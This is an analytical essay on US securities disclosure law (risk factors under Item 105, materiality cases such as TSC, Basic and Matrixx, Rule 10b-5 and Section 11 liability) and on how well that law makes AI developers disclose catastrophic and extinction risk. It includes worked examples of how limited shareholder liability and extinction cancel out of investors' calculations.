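# Securities risk disclosure as a model for candor about AI risk

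## How companies must tell investors about risk

Securities disclosure law requires a company to publish facts about itself before it sells shares or bonds to the public, and to keep publishing them for as long as the public can trade those securities. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, writes the detailed rules and enforces them. A company's disclosures must include an account of its risks. Lawyers call each entry a risk factor, meaning a statement of something that makes the investment speculative or risky.

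In 2026 the duty reached companies whose products may endanger people other than their investors. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Many researchers, and some of the developers themselves, think these models carry catastrophic risk, which ranges from mass death or very large damage to human extinction. Statutes that use the term set their own numerical thresholds. When Anthropic published the document for its first public share sale in October 2026, it warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law attaches penalties to what a company tells buyers in such a document, but not to what it says in a blog post or an interview. Whether that law is a good model for telling the public about AI risk depends on how it works.

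### Disclosure in place of approval

Before 1933 the states regulated share sales. Under many of their "blue sky" laws, which began in Kansas in 1911, a state official could forbid an offering that looked unfair or unsound. After the crash of 1929, Congress chose to require disclosure instead. The preamble of the 1933 Act gives its purpose as "full and fair disclosure of the character of securities", and the Act does not let the federal regulator stop an offering merely because the business is a bad one. The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, restates the reasoning in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026). He says that markets work best when investors decide on honest information, and that Congress did not want regulators to decide for them. A company may therefore sell shares in a venture that will probably fail, or that many people think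 dangerous, as long as it discloses this to buyers. The cover of the prospectus must state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities.

This reasoning assumes that the people who receive a warning can act on it. Investors can keep their money or offer a lower price, but these options do not protect people who live with a product's dangers and own none of its maker's shares.

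In practice, disclosure and approval are closer than they are in theory. A company cannot complete a public sale until its registration with the SEC takes effect, and the SEC's staff have used this requirement to press companies for changes. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalls that in 2012 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, wanted to send shareholder disputes to mandatory arbitration. The staff told Carlyle that its registration would not take effect while the clause remained, and Carlyle removed it. No written rule supported the demand, and the Commission voted three to one in September 2025 to end the practice. In the same speech, Atkins complains about "comply or explain" rules, under which a company must either have, say, a nominating committee or explain why it has none. A company may then set up the committee whether or not it suits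 the business, which Atkins calls "regulation by shaming". This effect is also some evidence that a duty to publish can change what companies do without ordering them to change, which matters to anyone who hopes disclosure would make AI developers more careful.

### The documents

The prospectus is the document a company gives to buyers when it first sells shares to the public. It is the main part of the registration statement that the company files with the SEC on Form S-1. SEC staff read the draft and send written comments, and the company amends the text, often several times. Companies can file early drafts confidentially. Anthropic had done so by the start of June 2026, according to Good Morning America's *SpaceX, Anthropic* (2026). The public first saw its prospectus more than four months later.

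A prospectus describes a company at one moment. The 1934 Act extends the duty to disclose into the years of trading that follow, through periodic and current reports. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts, management's discussion of the results and, in Item 1A, the risk factors. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, must give any material changes to those risk factors. A company files a current report, Form 8-K, to announce certain important events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive, usually within four business days. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the list. The list has no item for dangerous behavior by an AI model as such, so a developer would have to file only if the episode also fell under another item.

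Outside those events, companies report on a fixed schedule. The largest have 60 days after the end of their financial year to file the annual report, and smaller ones have 90. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let every company report twice a year instead of quarterly. An AI developer that chose to do so would have fewer fixed dates for revising its risk factors, although several generations of a model can appear within a year.

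### What Item 105 asks for

Regulation S-K contains most of the SEC's requirements for the narrative parts of these documents, and its Item 105 governs risk factors. For decades companies listed risks only when they sold securities. In 2005 the SEC extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports. Atkins, who supported the change as a commissioner, says he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk section is now, on average, one of the longest in the annual report.

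Item 105 requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it, or in the particular offering, speculative or risky. (Material means, roughly, important to a reasonable investor.) The company must organize the discussion under headings, give each risk a subheading that describes it, and explain concisely how the risk affects the company or the securities on sale. In a registration statement, the company must write the section in plain English and place it directly after the summary or, if there is none, after the cover or pricing pages (FindLaw, *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*).

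The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) requires companies to disclose "material" risk factors, where the older rule had asked for the "most significant" ones. Companies must put generic risks, which could apply to any business, at the end of the section under the caption "General Risk Factors". They must also add a summary of no more than two pages if the section is longer than fifteen. The SEC expected the disclosures to become "more tailored to the particular facts and circumstances of each registrant" (quoted in the National Law Review), and possibly shorter. The amendments failed to make them shorter. According to Atkins, some companies may have cut their sections to under fifteen pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

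Item 105 does not require a company to say how probable a risk is, how large the harm would be, or what the company is doing about it. SEC staff have often told companies to remove reassurances about mitigation from the section. Most importantly for AI, a company has to explain only how a risk affects the company itself. A developer that believes its model could help someone make a biological weapon can meet the rule with a paragraph on the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that would follow, mentioning the deaths only as the cause of those costs.

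### Who has to file

Three kinds of company must file regular reports with the SEC, according to its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026): companies with securities on an exchange, companies that have completed a registered public offering, and companies whose shares are widely held. Broadly, a company's shares count as widely held if it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who do not count as wealthy or expert investors. The count excludes employees who received their shares as pay. A company can therefore employ thousands of people and raise billions of dollars from investment funds without filing a 10-K.

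The anti-fraud rules apply to the sale of any security, so a private company still may not lie to the funds that buy its shares. If it pays staff in shares worth more than a certain amount, it must also describe the risks to them. But it makes these disclosures privately, usually under confidentiality agreements, and does not have to publish any document.

Most of the leading AI developers were outside the securities disclosure system until 2026. In early June of that year, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still privately held, with share sales expected in the coming months. The exceptions were developers inside companies that had listed long before, such as Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet files annual reports covering everything from advertising to data centers. When a stand-alone developer had to start disclosing therefore depended on how it chose to raise money, not on how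 dangerous its models were. A developer that can find enough private capital may stay outside the system indefinitely.

### The plans to cut the rules back

The developers were arriving just as the SEC set out to reduce what public companies must disclose. In January 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) opened a review of the whole regulation, with comments due by April 13. By July the SEC had received more than a hundred letters, and Atkins was still considering ideas from them. On November 13 the SEC (2026) published proposed amendments to one part of the regulation, Item 402, which covers executive pay. That proposal and many of the SEC's other recent ones are not final rules, and the existing requirements remain in force, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

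In February, Atkins floated two ideas for Item 105. Under the first, the SEC or the company would keep a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters and geopolitical trouble, and the annual report would refer to it. The second is a safe harbor, which would protect a company from liability for leaving out the effects of publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Both ideas target generic text, which is common. But a catastrophe caused by AI would also affect most companies, and newspapers discuss the possibility daily. An AI developer's lawyers could therefore argue that this risk belongs on the common list or inside the safe harbor, even though it begins in their client's own laboratories. Any rule along these lines would need an exception for the company that creates the hazard.

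Some commenters suggest a "materiality overlay", which would let companies leave out any information required by Regulation S-K that is not material. Atkins finds the idea promising. The overlay would change little for risk factors, since Item 105 already requires companies to disclose only material ones.

The SEC's filer-status proposal of May 2026 would let many more public companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. The smallest companies, about 44 percent of the total, can already do this under a lighter set of rules, and the proposal would raise that share to about 81 percent. A company would have to follow the full rules only if its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, had been at least $2 billion for two years running and it had been reporting for at least 60 consecutive months. The 60-month condition would apply to companies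 of any size. If the SEC adopts the rule as it stands, an AI developer that went public in 2026 could describe its risks in the prospectus and then leave them out of every annual report until about 2031.

The SEC has a case for this. A five-year run-in might persuade more companies to go public, where they disclose far more than they would in private, which matters for AI developers. The run-in would exempt few companies from the full rules, which would cover 19.2 percent of current registrants with it and 20.7 percent without it. Companies that qualify for the lighter rules account for only about 6.5 percent of the market's total public float. Many of them would probably keep publishing risk factors voluntarily, because warnings help to defend against lawsuits.

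In a comment letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) answers that the companies the SEC would newly excuse are not small. They include the turbine maker GE Vernova, with $144 billion in public float and some 75,000 employees, and the website Reddit, with $21 billion. Georgiev also thinks a share of total market value is the wrong measure, because the existing rules apply to each company separately and not to the market as one portfolio. That objection is even stronger for AI, because the SEC calculated its percentages from companies that were already reporting. The percentages therefore leave out developers that Good Morning America described two weeks later as potentially worth a trillion dollars each. The SEC asked commenters whether the very largest newcomers need the full five years, and there is no obvious reason they would.

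### Five questions for any disclosure system

Investor disclosure rules are one way to make companies talk about danger, and legislators have begun to create others. The features described so far suggest five questions to ask about all of them.

1. Does it reach the people at risk? Anyone can read a prospectus on the SEC's website, but the company writes it for buyers, and buyers are the people who can most easily act on it. A system might publish everything and still leave those in danger uninformed, or informed and unable to do anything.

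2. Does it cover the harm they face? Item 105 asks how a risk affects the company. Where harm to the public turns into a loss for shareholders, the two accounts may largely agree. They come apart when the victims cannot sue, or when the harm is so great that no company would be left to pay.

3. Is it specific? "Our models could be misused" is true of every developer. A reader learns more from a statement that names the model, the kind of misuse and the evidence, and that no competitor could copy into its own filing unchanged.

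4. Is it timely? A yearly report may suit a danger that builds over decades. An AI developer can train a new model, discover an alarming ability in it and put it to use inside the company between one report and the next.

5. Is there a penalty for falsehood? Securities law has an unusual strength here, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus and the government can prosecute deliberate fraud. But penalties also affect what a company decides to leave out, so this question needs an answer for silence as well as for lies.

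## When a risk is material

Item 105 covers only "material" factors, so a company may leave out any danger that isn't material. The Supreme Court defined materiality in three cases, which concerned a takeover, a merger and a cold remedy. The resulting test works well for most business risks but poorly for catastrophic ones, because shareholders' financial losses cannot exceed the value of their shares, and because an extinction would harm people who declined to buy the shares as much as those who bought them.

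### The reasonable investor

In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries from the founder's family and put five of its people on TSC's ten-member board. The board then agreed to sell TSC's assets to National in exchange for National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. The statement asking TSC's shareholders to approve the deal omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. It also omitted that the investment bank that had judged the terms to be fair had valued each warrant at about $3.50, when the market price was $5.25. An appeals court calculated that the lower figure would cut the premium for ordinary shareholders from 22 percent to 2. It held the omissions material because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered them important.

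In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact left out of such a statement is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would find it important when they cast their votes. This replaced a looser test, which asked whether a shareholder "might" consider it important. Disclosing the fact need not have changed the vote, but it must be likely that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information shareholders had. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that under a looser standard, managers who feared a lawsuit over every small omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

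The Court relied heavily on the "total mix" of information. The statement had already disclosed National's 34 percent stake and its five directors, so the Court could not say that the chairmanship was obviously important as well, and it left that question for trial. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. Most investors have read that some experts fear human extinction, so repeating this in a prospectus adds little. A developer's own test results, or an account of the dangers its safety team could not rule out, would add more, because outsiders do not have that information.

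### Events that may never happen

Most risk factors describe things that may not occur. The U.S. Supreme Court considered when such uncertain events are material in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976, and during 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied the talks three times. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on price and structure, because early talks often collapse.

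The Court refused to draw a line there. It applied the *TSC* standard to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, and rejected the idea that investors are too simple to understand that a deal may fall through. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude, a test the Court took from a 1968 appeals decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*. A large enough event can be material even if it is unlikely. The Court endorsed an earlier judge's view that a takeover of a small company can become material at an early stage because it means the company's "death".

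A court estimates the probability by looking at how seriously the people in charge took the matter. In a merger, the signs include board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. The closest equivalents at an AI developer would be what the board discussed, what the safety staff reported to it and how much the company spent on precautions.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) remark that people who study AI risk also weigh probability against magnitude. But people who study AI risk usually mean magnitude for the world, whereas the Court meant magnitude for the company that issued the shares, "in light of the totality of the company activity". A $10 billion loss from an accident would ruin a developer worth $5 billion, but it would be only two-thirds of one percent of the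 value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. US agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million per death when they assess safety rules, so $10 billion corresponds to about a thousand deaths. This comparison is too simple, since an accident that killed a thousand people would also drive away customers and bring new regulation. Still, a more valuable developer can regard a larger accident as minor.

### Evidence short of proof

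Matrixx Initiatives made 70 percent of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*. Some users reported losing their sense of smell. Matrixx told the public that any suggestion of a link was "completely unfounded and misleading". When shareholders sued, it argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and therefore could not be material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in March 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

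The justices agreed with Matrixx that the mere existence of such reports is not enough, but the additional evidence need not be statistical. It can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports", as quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs*. According to the firm, the reports to Matrixx were more than a handful of anecdotes because they came from three medical professionals.

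This ruling supports the case for AI developers to disclose early evidence of danger. Nobody can assemble a statistically significant sample of AI catastrophes, so the available evidence consists of laboratory tests, incidents and expert judgment. Under *Matrixx*, a developer cannot call such evidence immaterial merely because it falls short of proof. Otherwise, its lawyers might advise silence until the science is settled. A finding by the company's own researchers, in a test they designed to detect the danger, would count for much more than a stranger's anecdote about a chatbot.

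Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that, even after the ruling, the anti-fraud rule lets a company stay silent about material reports unless its silence makes something it has said misleading. The suit against Matrixx could proceed because Matrixx had denied the link. Item 105 does require companies to raise material risks themselves, but only in the filings it governs.

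The SEC's staff had made a similar point about accounts twelve years earlier, in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Managers and auditors had come to assume that an error of less than 5 percent in an item such as net income was too small to matter. The bulletin accepts the 5 percent threshold only as a first step. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, puts the company in breach of a regulation or loan agreement, raises managers' pay, or conceals an unlawful transaction. The staff add that when managers misstate a figure on purpose, their intent is evidence of materiality, since they presumably expected investors to care.

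The bulletin sets out the staff's views and is not a rule, and it concerns financial statements, not risk factors. Its reasoning about intent still applies fairly well to disclosures about AI risk. A developer that deliberately softened its account of an alarming test result would have trouble arguing later that no investor would have cared. But the staff's list of factors does not include how many people outside the company a danger could hurt. Every factor on it concerns the company's finances, its managers or its compliance with rules and contracts.

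### What shareholders can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, which means the most they can lose is the value of their shares. If a company owes more than it owns, its creditors and victims can take everything the company has, but not the shareholders' homes and savings.

Let V be the value of the company, H the harm that a disaster would do, and p the probability of the disaster. The total expected harm is p × H. The shareholders' expected loss is p times the smaller of H and V. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The total expected harm is $100 billion. The shareholders' expected loss is 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. The other $85 billion falls on outsiders and is not part of the investor's calculation.

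| Harm if the disaster happens | Total expected harm | Expected loss to shareholders | Expected loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | $85 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $15 billion | $985 billion |

These calculations assume that the company compensates its victims in full until its money runs out. Victims often recover less, because they have died, live in another country or cannot prove what caused their injury. If the company had to pay for only 5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster, it would pay $500 billion, and the shareholders' expected loss would drop to $5 billion. The calculations can also understate the shareholders' loss. If a government shut a developer down after an accident that did far less than $1.5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose more than the victims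 did.

The cap does not usually excuse a company from mentioning a disaster. A 1 percent chance of losing the whole company is probably material under *Basic*, which treats such a loss as an event of the highest magnitude. But once a disaster is large enough to wipe out the company, shareholders have no financial use for knowing whether it would do $1.5 trillion of damage or $100 trillion. A company can therefore disclose everything that affects its investors' money and still omit the size of the damage, which matters most to everyone else.

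Full information would not align the two groups' interests either. A precaution that cost the developer $20 billion and eliminated the 1 percent risk would spare the world $100 billion in expected harm, so it would be well worth having. But it would save shareholders only $15 billion of the $20 billion they spent on it, so even fully informed shareholders would vote against it if they considered only this investment.

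Some who want more disclosure about AI accept the company's losses as the right measure. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies promptly report material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require widespread repairs for customers, and the loss of another company's model. They want the duty to depend on consequences for a company's "operations, customers, or financial results" rather than on abstract capabilities. Such reports would be useful to investors, but they would not necessarily cover a model that could help design a pathogen if nobody had yet misused it.

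For investors who own the whole market through an index fund, losses from a $10 trillion disaster would not be limited to V, because it would also damage the other companies they own. But refusing to buy the developer's shares would not protect the rest of their portfolio.

### The extinction puzzle

Extinction would make everything an investor has worthless. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a developer's share and a government bond, and plans to sell either one in ten years. Let q be the probability that AI kills everyone before then. If people survive, the share will be worth S on average and the bond B. If they do not, both will be worth nothing. The buyer is therefore comparing (1 − q) × S with (1 − q) × B. The factor (1 − q) cancels, so the choice is the same whether q is 1 percent or 50 percent. An ordinary death is different because it leaves heirs who would inherit the better investment.

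Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a more general version that does not depend on simple averages. Economists price an asset by multiplying its payout in each possible future by a weight, M, which reflects how much investors value an extra dollar in that future. After extinction, M is zero. For two assets, X and Y, that pay out on the same date and at no other time, the ratio of prices is:

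price of X / price of Y = E[M × X | M > 0] / E[M × Y | M > 0]

E stands for the expected value, and the condition M > 0 restricts it to futures in which money still has value. The probability of extinction drops out. (So does the probability of a world so abundant that nobody needs money.)

If that is right, a risk of extinction may fail the *TSC* test when an investor is deciding whether to buy, however large the risk is. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a half-joking post on a blog for corporate lawyers, Ervine (2026) points out that a warning about "investment" risk presupposes that investing continues, and wonders who would be left to sue. But she calls extinction the worst risk of all, and thinks it would be strange for a company to promise that AI could transform the world without mentioning that AI could end it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five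 Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) says such a warning would be either "the most material risk factor ever filed" or "a category error", and that competent lawyers could argue for either view.

### Why investors might still care

Extinction is unlikely to be the only bad outcome, or the first. A developer whose models could kill everyone could probably also cause a disaster that people survive, and a government that feared extinction might restrict the company before either happened. A survivable disaster or government restrictions would hurt shareholders, who would still be alive to bear the losses. Suppose a company's managers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the chance of a survivable disaster or a government shutdown at 15 percent. The 15 percent risk is plainly material, and evidence for the extinction risk is likely to be evidence for it as well.

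This reply works for most of the ways AI might go wrong, but fails for a catastrophe that arrives without warning. It also tends to recast the danger as a business risk. When Ervine ran a few quick searches of company filings, she found warnings that AI might affect human rights, privacy or employment, followed by the reputational damage and lawsuits that could result. State of AI predicted that Anthropic's prospectus would treat catastrophic risk the same way, but the company did name the danger itself when it filed.

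An investor may also have reasons that are not financial. Some people would refuse to fund a company that they thought might kill their children, whatever the return. The wording of *TSC* allows for such reasons, since it requires that a fact be important to a reasonable shareholder, but not that the importance be financial. In a footnote, the Court also observed that the SEC made the rule under a power to promote "the public interest" as well as to protect investors. But judges and regulators have mostly pictured the reasonable investor as someone who wants a return, and the SEC's current leadership intends to keep that view. A company that left out extinction risk would therefore have the stronger argument that non-financial reasons don't count, though it could not be sure of winning.

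The purpose of the information matters too. *TSC* concerned a vote. A shareholder voting on a director, or on a proposal to slow the training of new models, has good reason to want to know how likely extinction is, because the vote might change the odds. Buyers in a company's first share sale also have a little influence, since their money pays for the next model. One person's effect is tiny in either case, and outside shareholders may have almost none at companies where the founders hold most of the votes. Still, the cancellation depends on the investor being unable to affect q, which is less true of a vote than of a purchase on the stock exchange.

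Finally, leaders' beliefs about extinction affect how they will run a company. State of AI reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade was above 10 percent. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned over the danger. Hubinger added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Even an investor who ignores the possibility of extinction can use this information, because a company whose senior staff hold such views may delay a profitable model, lose researchers or lobby for rules that limit its own growth.

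This reply is the hardest to dismiss because it holds even if the probability of extinction itself cancels out. It supports disclosing the belief without requiring anyone to show that the belief is correct. State of AI notes that such a number is a considered guess, that other serious researchers give far lower ones, and that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. One employee's estimate is also not the company's. But under *Basic*, the views of people at the top are evidence of probability, and if a chief executive or a board shared Hubinger's estimate, it would be hard to call that unimportant.

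No American court appears to have ruled on whether extinction risk is material, and it is hard to imagine a case that would test that question alone. The shareholders in *Basic* claimed that false statements had distorted the price at which they sold. Shareholders who sued over extinction risk would need to point to a similar distortion. If a developer's shares fell when hidden evidence of danger came out, the most likely causes would be fear of regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. A judge could find the evidence material on those grounds without deciding whether extinction risk itself is material.

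### Whether prices can register extinction

If market prices responded to extinction risk, the public could at least learn something from them about how large investors think the risk is. Economists have looked for this response mainly in interest rates. Extinction risk cancels out when investors compare assets that pay out at the same time, but it can still affect the choice between spending now and saving for later. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has less reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a general fear of extinction would therefore reduce saving and push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Hopes of explosive growth would do the same, because people who expect to be rich later want to spend some of that money today.

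In the simplest models, an annual risk of extinction adds to the real interest rate one for one. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so if every investor came to share it, long-term real rates should be about one percentage point higher. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Their evidence on growth is fairly direct, and includes inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. For mortality, they rely on other researchers' findings about how the prospect of death affects saving. They consider share prices a much poorer gauge, because fear of extinction lowers them while hopes of growth can move them in either direction.

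Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the decline lasted about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If investors had taken such progress as a sign of approaching extinction, and nothing else had affected yields, yields should have risen. In the simplest version of their model, the average movement around a release could reflect a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual growth, or a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance.

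Neither reading fits good news about AI very naturally, and several economists have proposed others. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI automates most work and the gains are unequal. In the model, growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi list other possibilities, including that AI makes the wealthy richer and they save more, or that it improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. It seems fair to conclude that bond investors pay attention to AI, but that nobody can yet infer a probability of extinction from their behavior.

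Even a perfect measurement would be of limited use for judging a particular company, because an interest rate applies to the whole economy. If investors feared that one developer's model would kill everyone, they would pay less for a supermarket's distant profits as well as the developer's, so their fear would not penalize the developer for creating the danger.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes one way extinction risk could matter to a particular share. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and a preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest. In the model, people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. With a 1 percent chance of such an upheaval in each period, AI shares become roughly twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Adding a risk of extinction narrows the gap, because extinction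 replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid off. Chen concedes in the preface that the agents handled this step a little carelessly and that consumption after extinction is better left undefined than set to zero, but this does not change the direction of the effect.

The point applies beyond insurance. Suppose a developer's share will be worth $1,000 if AI brings an economic boom, which has a 10 percent chance, and $50 otherwise. On average it will be worth $145, which beats a bond that will pay $120. Suppose also that half of the booms would end in extinction. Among the futures that people survive, the chance of a boom drops to about 5 percent and the share's average value drops to $100, so the bond is the better purchase. The probability of extinction still cancels, as in Andrews and Farboodi's formula, but extinction removes half of the most profitable futures from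 the comparison. A buyer who cares only about money would therefore want to know whether the breakthroughs advertised in a prospectus are also the ones most likely to kill everyone.

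## How liability shapes what is said and left unsaid

A company that hides a material danger may not owe its investors damages. Its liability depends on which document it was writing, whether it misled investors or only stayed silent, and often what its managers knew. Securities lawyers draft risk factors with those conditions in mind.

### What investors must prove under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule at issue in *Basic*, covers annual and quarterly reports, and it can also reach press releases, interviews and social media posts. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in a Supreme Court case against Facebook, lists what investors must prove when they sue:

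1. Misstatement: the company said something materially false, or left out a material fact and so made its own words misleading.
2. Scienter: it meant to deceive, or was extremely reckless about the truth.
3. Connection: the deception had to do with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. Reliance: the investors relied on the misstatement. Since *Basic*, courts have usually presumed this for shares that trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects what the company has said.
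5. Loss: the investors lost money.
6. Loss causation: the misstatement caused the loss. Investors usually try to show that the share price fell when the truth came out.

The SEC has to prove only points 1 to 3.

Many suits fail because investors cannot show scienter, meaning intent or recklessness. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to set out facts that create a "strong inference" of it. Investors generally have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they depend on journalists, former employees and leaks. For an AI developer, the relevant facts would include safety tests that few people outside the company have seen.

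The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) shows how hard the standard is to meet. In March 2017 a Facebook spokesperson told journalists that an internal investigation had found no sign of wrongdoing in a consulting firm's work on two political campaigns. More than a year earlier, Facebook had told the firm that it was breaking Facebook's rules on user data. The court still dismissed the claim about the spokesperson's remarks, because the shareholders had shown only that the spokesperson should have known better, and carelessness is not fraud even when it leads to what the court called "head-scratching mistakes". The standard gives a company some reason to keep alarming findings from the people who speak for it, although executives who deliberately avoid the truth may still count as reckless.

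Loss causation also limits these suits. If a developer conceals a dangerous test result and nobody finds out, the share price does not fall and investors have no claim. They also have no claim if the result becomes public but the share price still does not fall, however much the result matters to people who live near a laboratory or depend on a power grid.

### Why a prospectus is riskier for the company

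Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue a company if its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, includes a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to defraud them or that they relied on the falsehood or omission, according to the law firm Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* (2015). Supreme Court opinions from 1976 and 1983 describe the company's liability as strict, according to *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability for misleading statements*, a note by Robbins Geller, a firm that represents investors.

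Suppose a developer's researchers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and nobody tells the executives before they sign the prospectus. If the prospectus states that the company's models cannot do this, the company is liable under Section 11 even though its executives believed the statement. Under Rule 10b-5, the executives' ignorance might defeat the claim.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable under Section 11, but they have a defense if they investigated carefully and reasonably believed the document. That defense gives them a reason to question the company's staff before the sale. At an AI developer, the banks' lawyers may be the first outsiders with a financial motive to ask the safety team what it left out of its published reports.

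Section 11 limits damages more than Rule 10b-5 does. It covers only losses below the offering price or the price the investor paid, whichever is lower. If a developer sells shares at $100, and an investor later buys some on the exchange at $140 and sells them at $70 after concealed test results come out, Section 11 allows at most $30 a share, the difference between $100 and $70. The company can reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor could claim whatever part of the $70 loss the concealment caused. If the price had fallen only to $110, the investor would get nothing under Section 11.

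Time limits on lawsuits matter when a danger takes years to cause harm. Investors must sue within three years of the offering under Section 11 and within five years of the misstatement under Rule 10b-5, with shorter limits once they discover the problem. If a prospectus hid a danger that first caused harm more than five years later, investors could no longer sue the company under either provision.

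Investors must also trace their shares to the defective registration statement. When the software company Slack listed its shares in 2019, registered and unregistered shares began trading together, and buyers could not tell which kind they had bought. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Section 11 requires buyers to show that they bought registered shares. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, used this rule to uphold the dismissal of a claim against Barclays. Tracing is easier after an ordinary initial public offering, because employees and early backers usually promise not to sell their shares for several months. Once those shares reach the market, later buyers may lose the protection of Section 11.

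### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was shrinking, and its shares fell 41 percent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their revenue, had obliged Macquarie to discuss the rule.

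In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that violating Item 303 is not enough to support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits lies and half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing on a subject. An omission creates a half-truth only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court's example of a half-truth is a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert.

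Item 105 belongs to the same regulation as Item 303, so the same reasoning should apply to risk factors. If a developer's annual report never mentions its researchers' fears of losing control of a model, investors cannot sue under this part of the rule for that omission alone. They may have a claim if the developer writes "we test every model for dangerous abilities before release" but omits that the latest model did badly on the test. The developer can reduce its exposure to such suits by deleting the sentence about testing.

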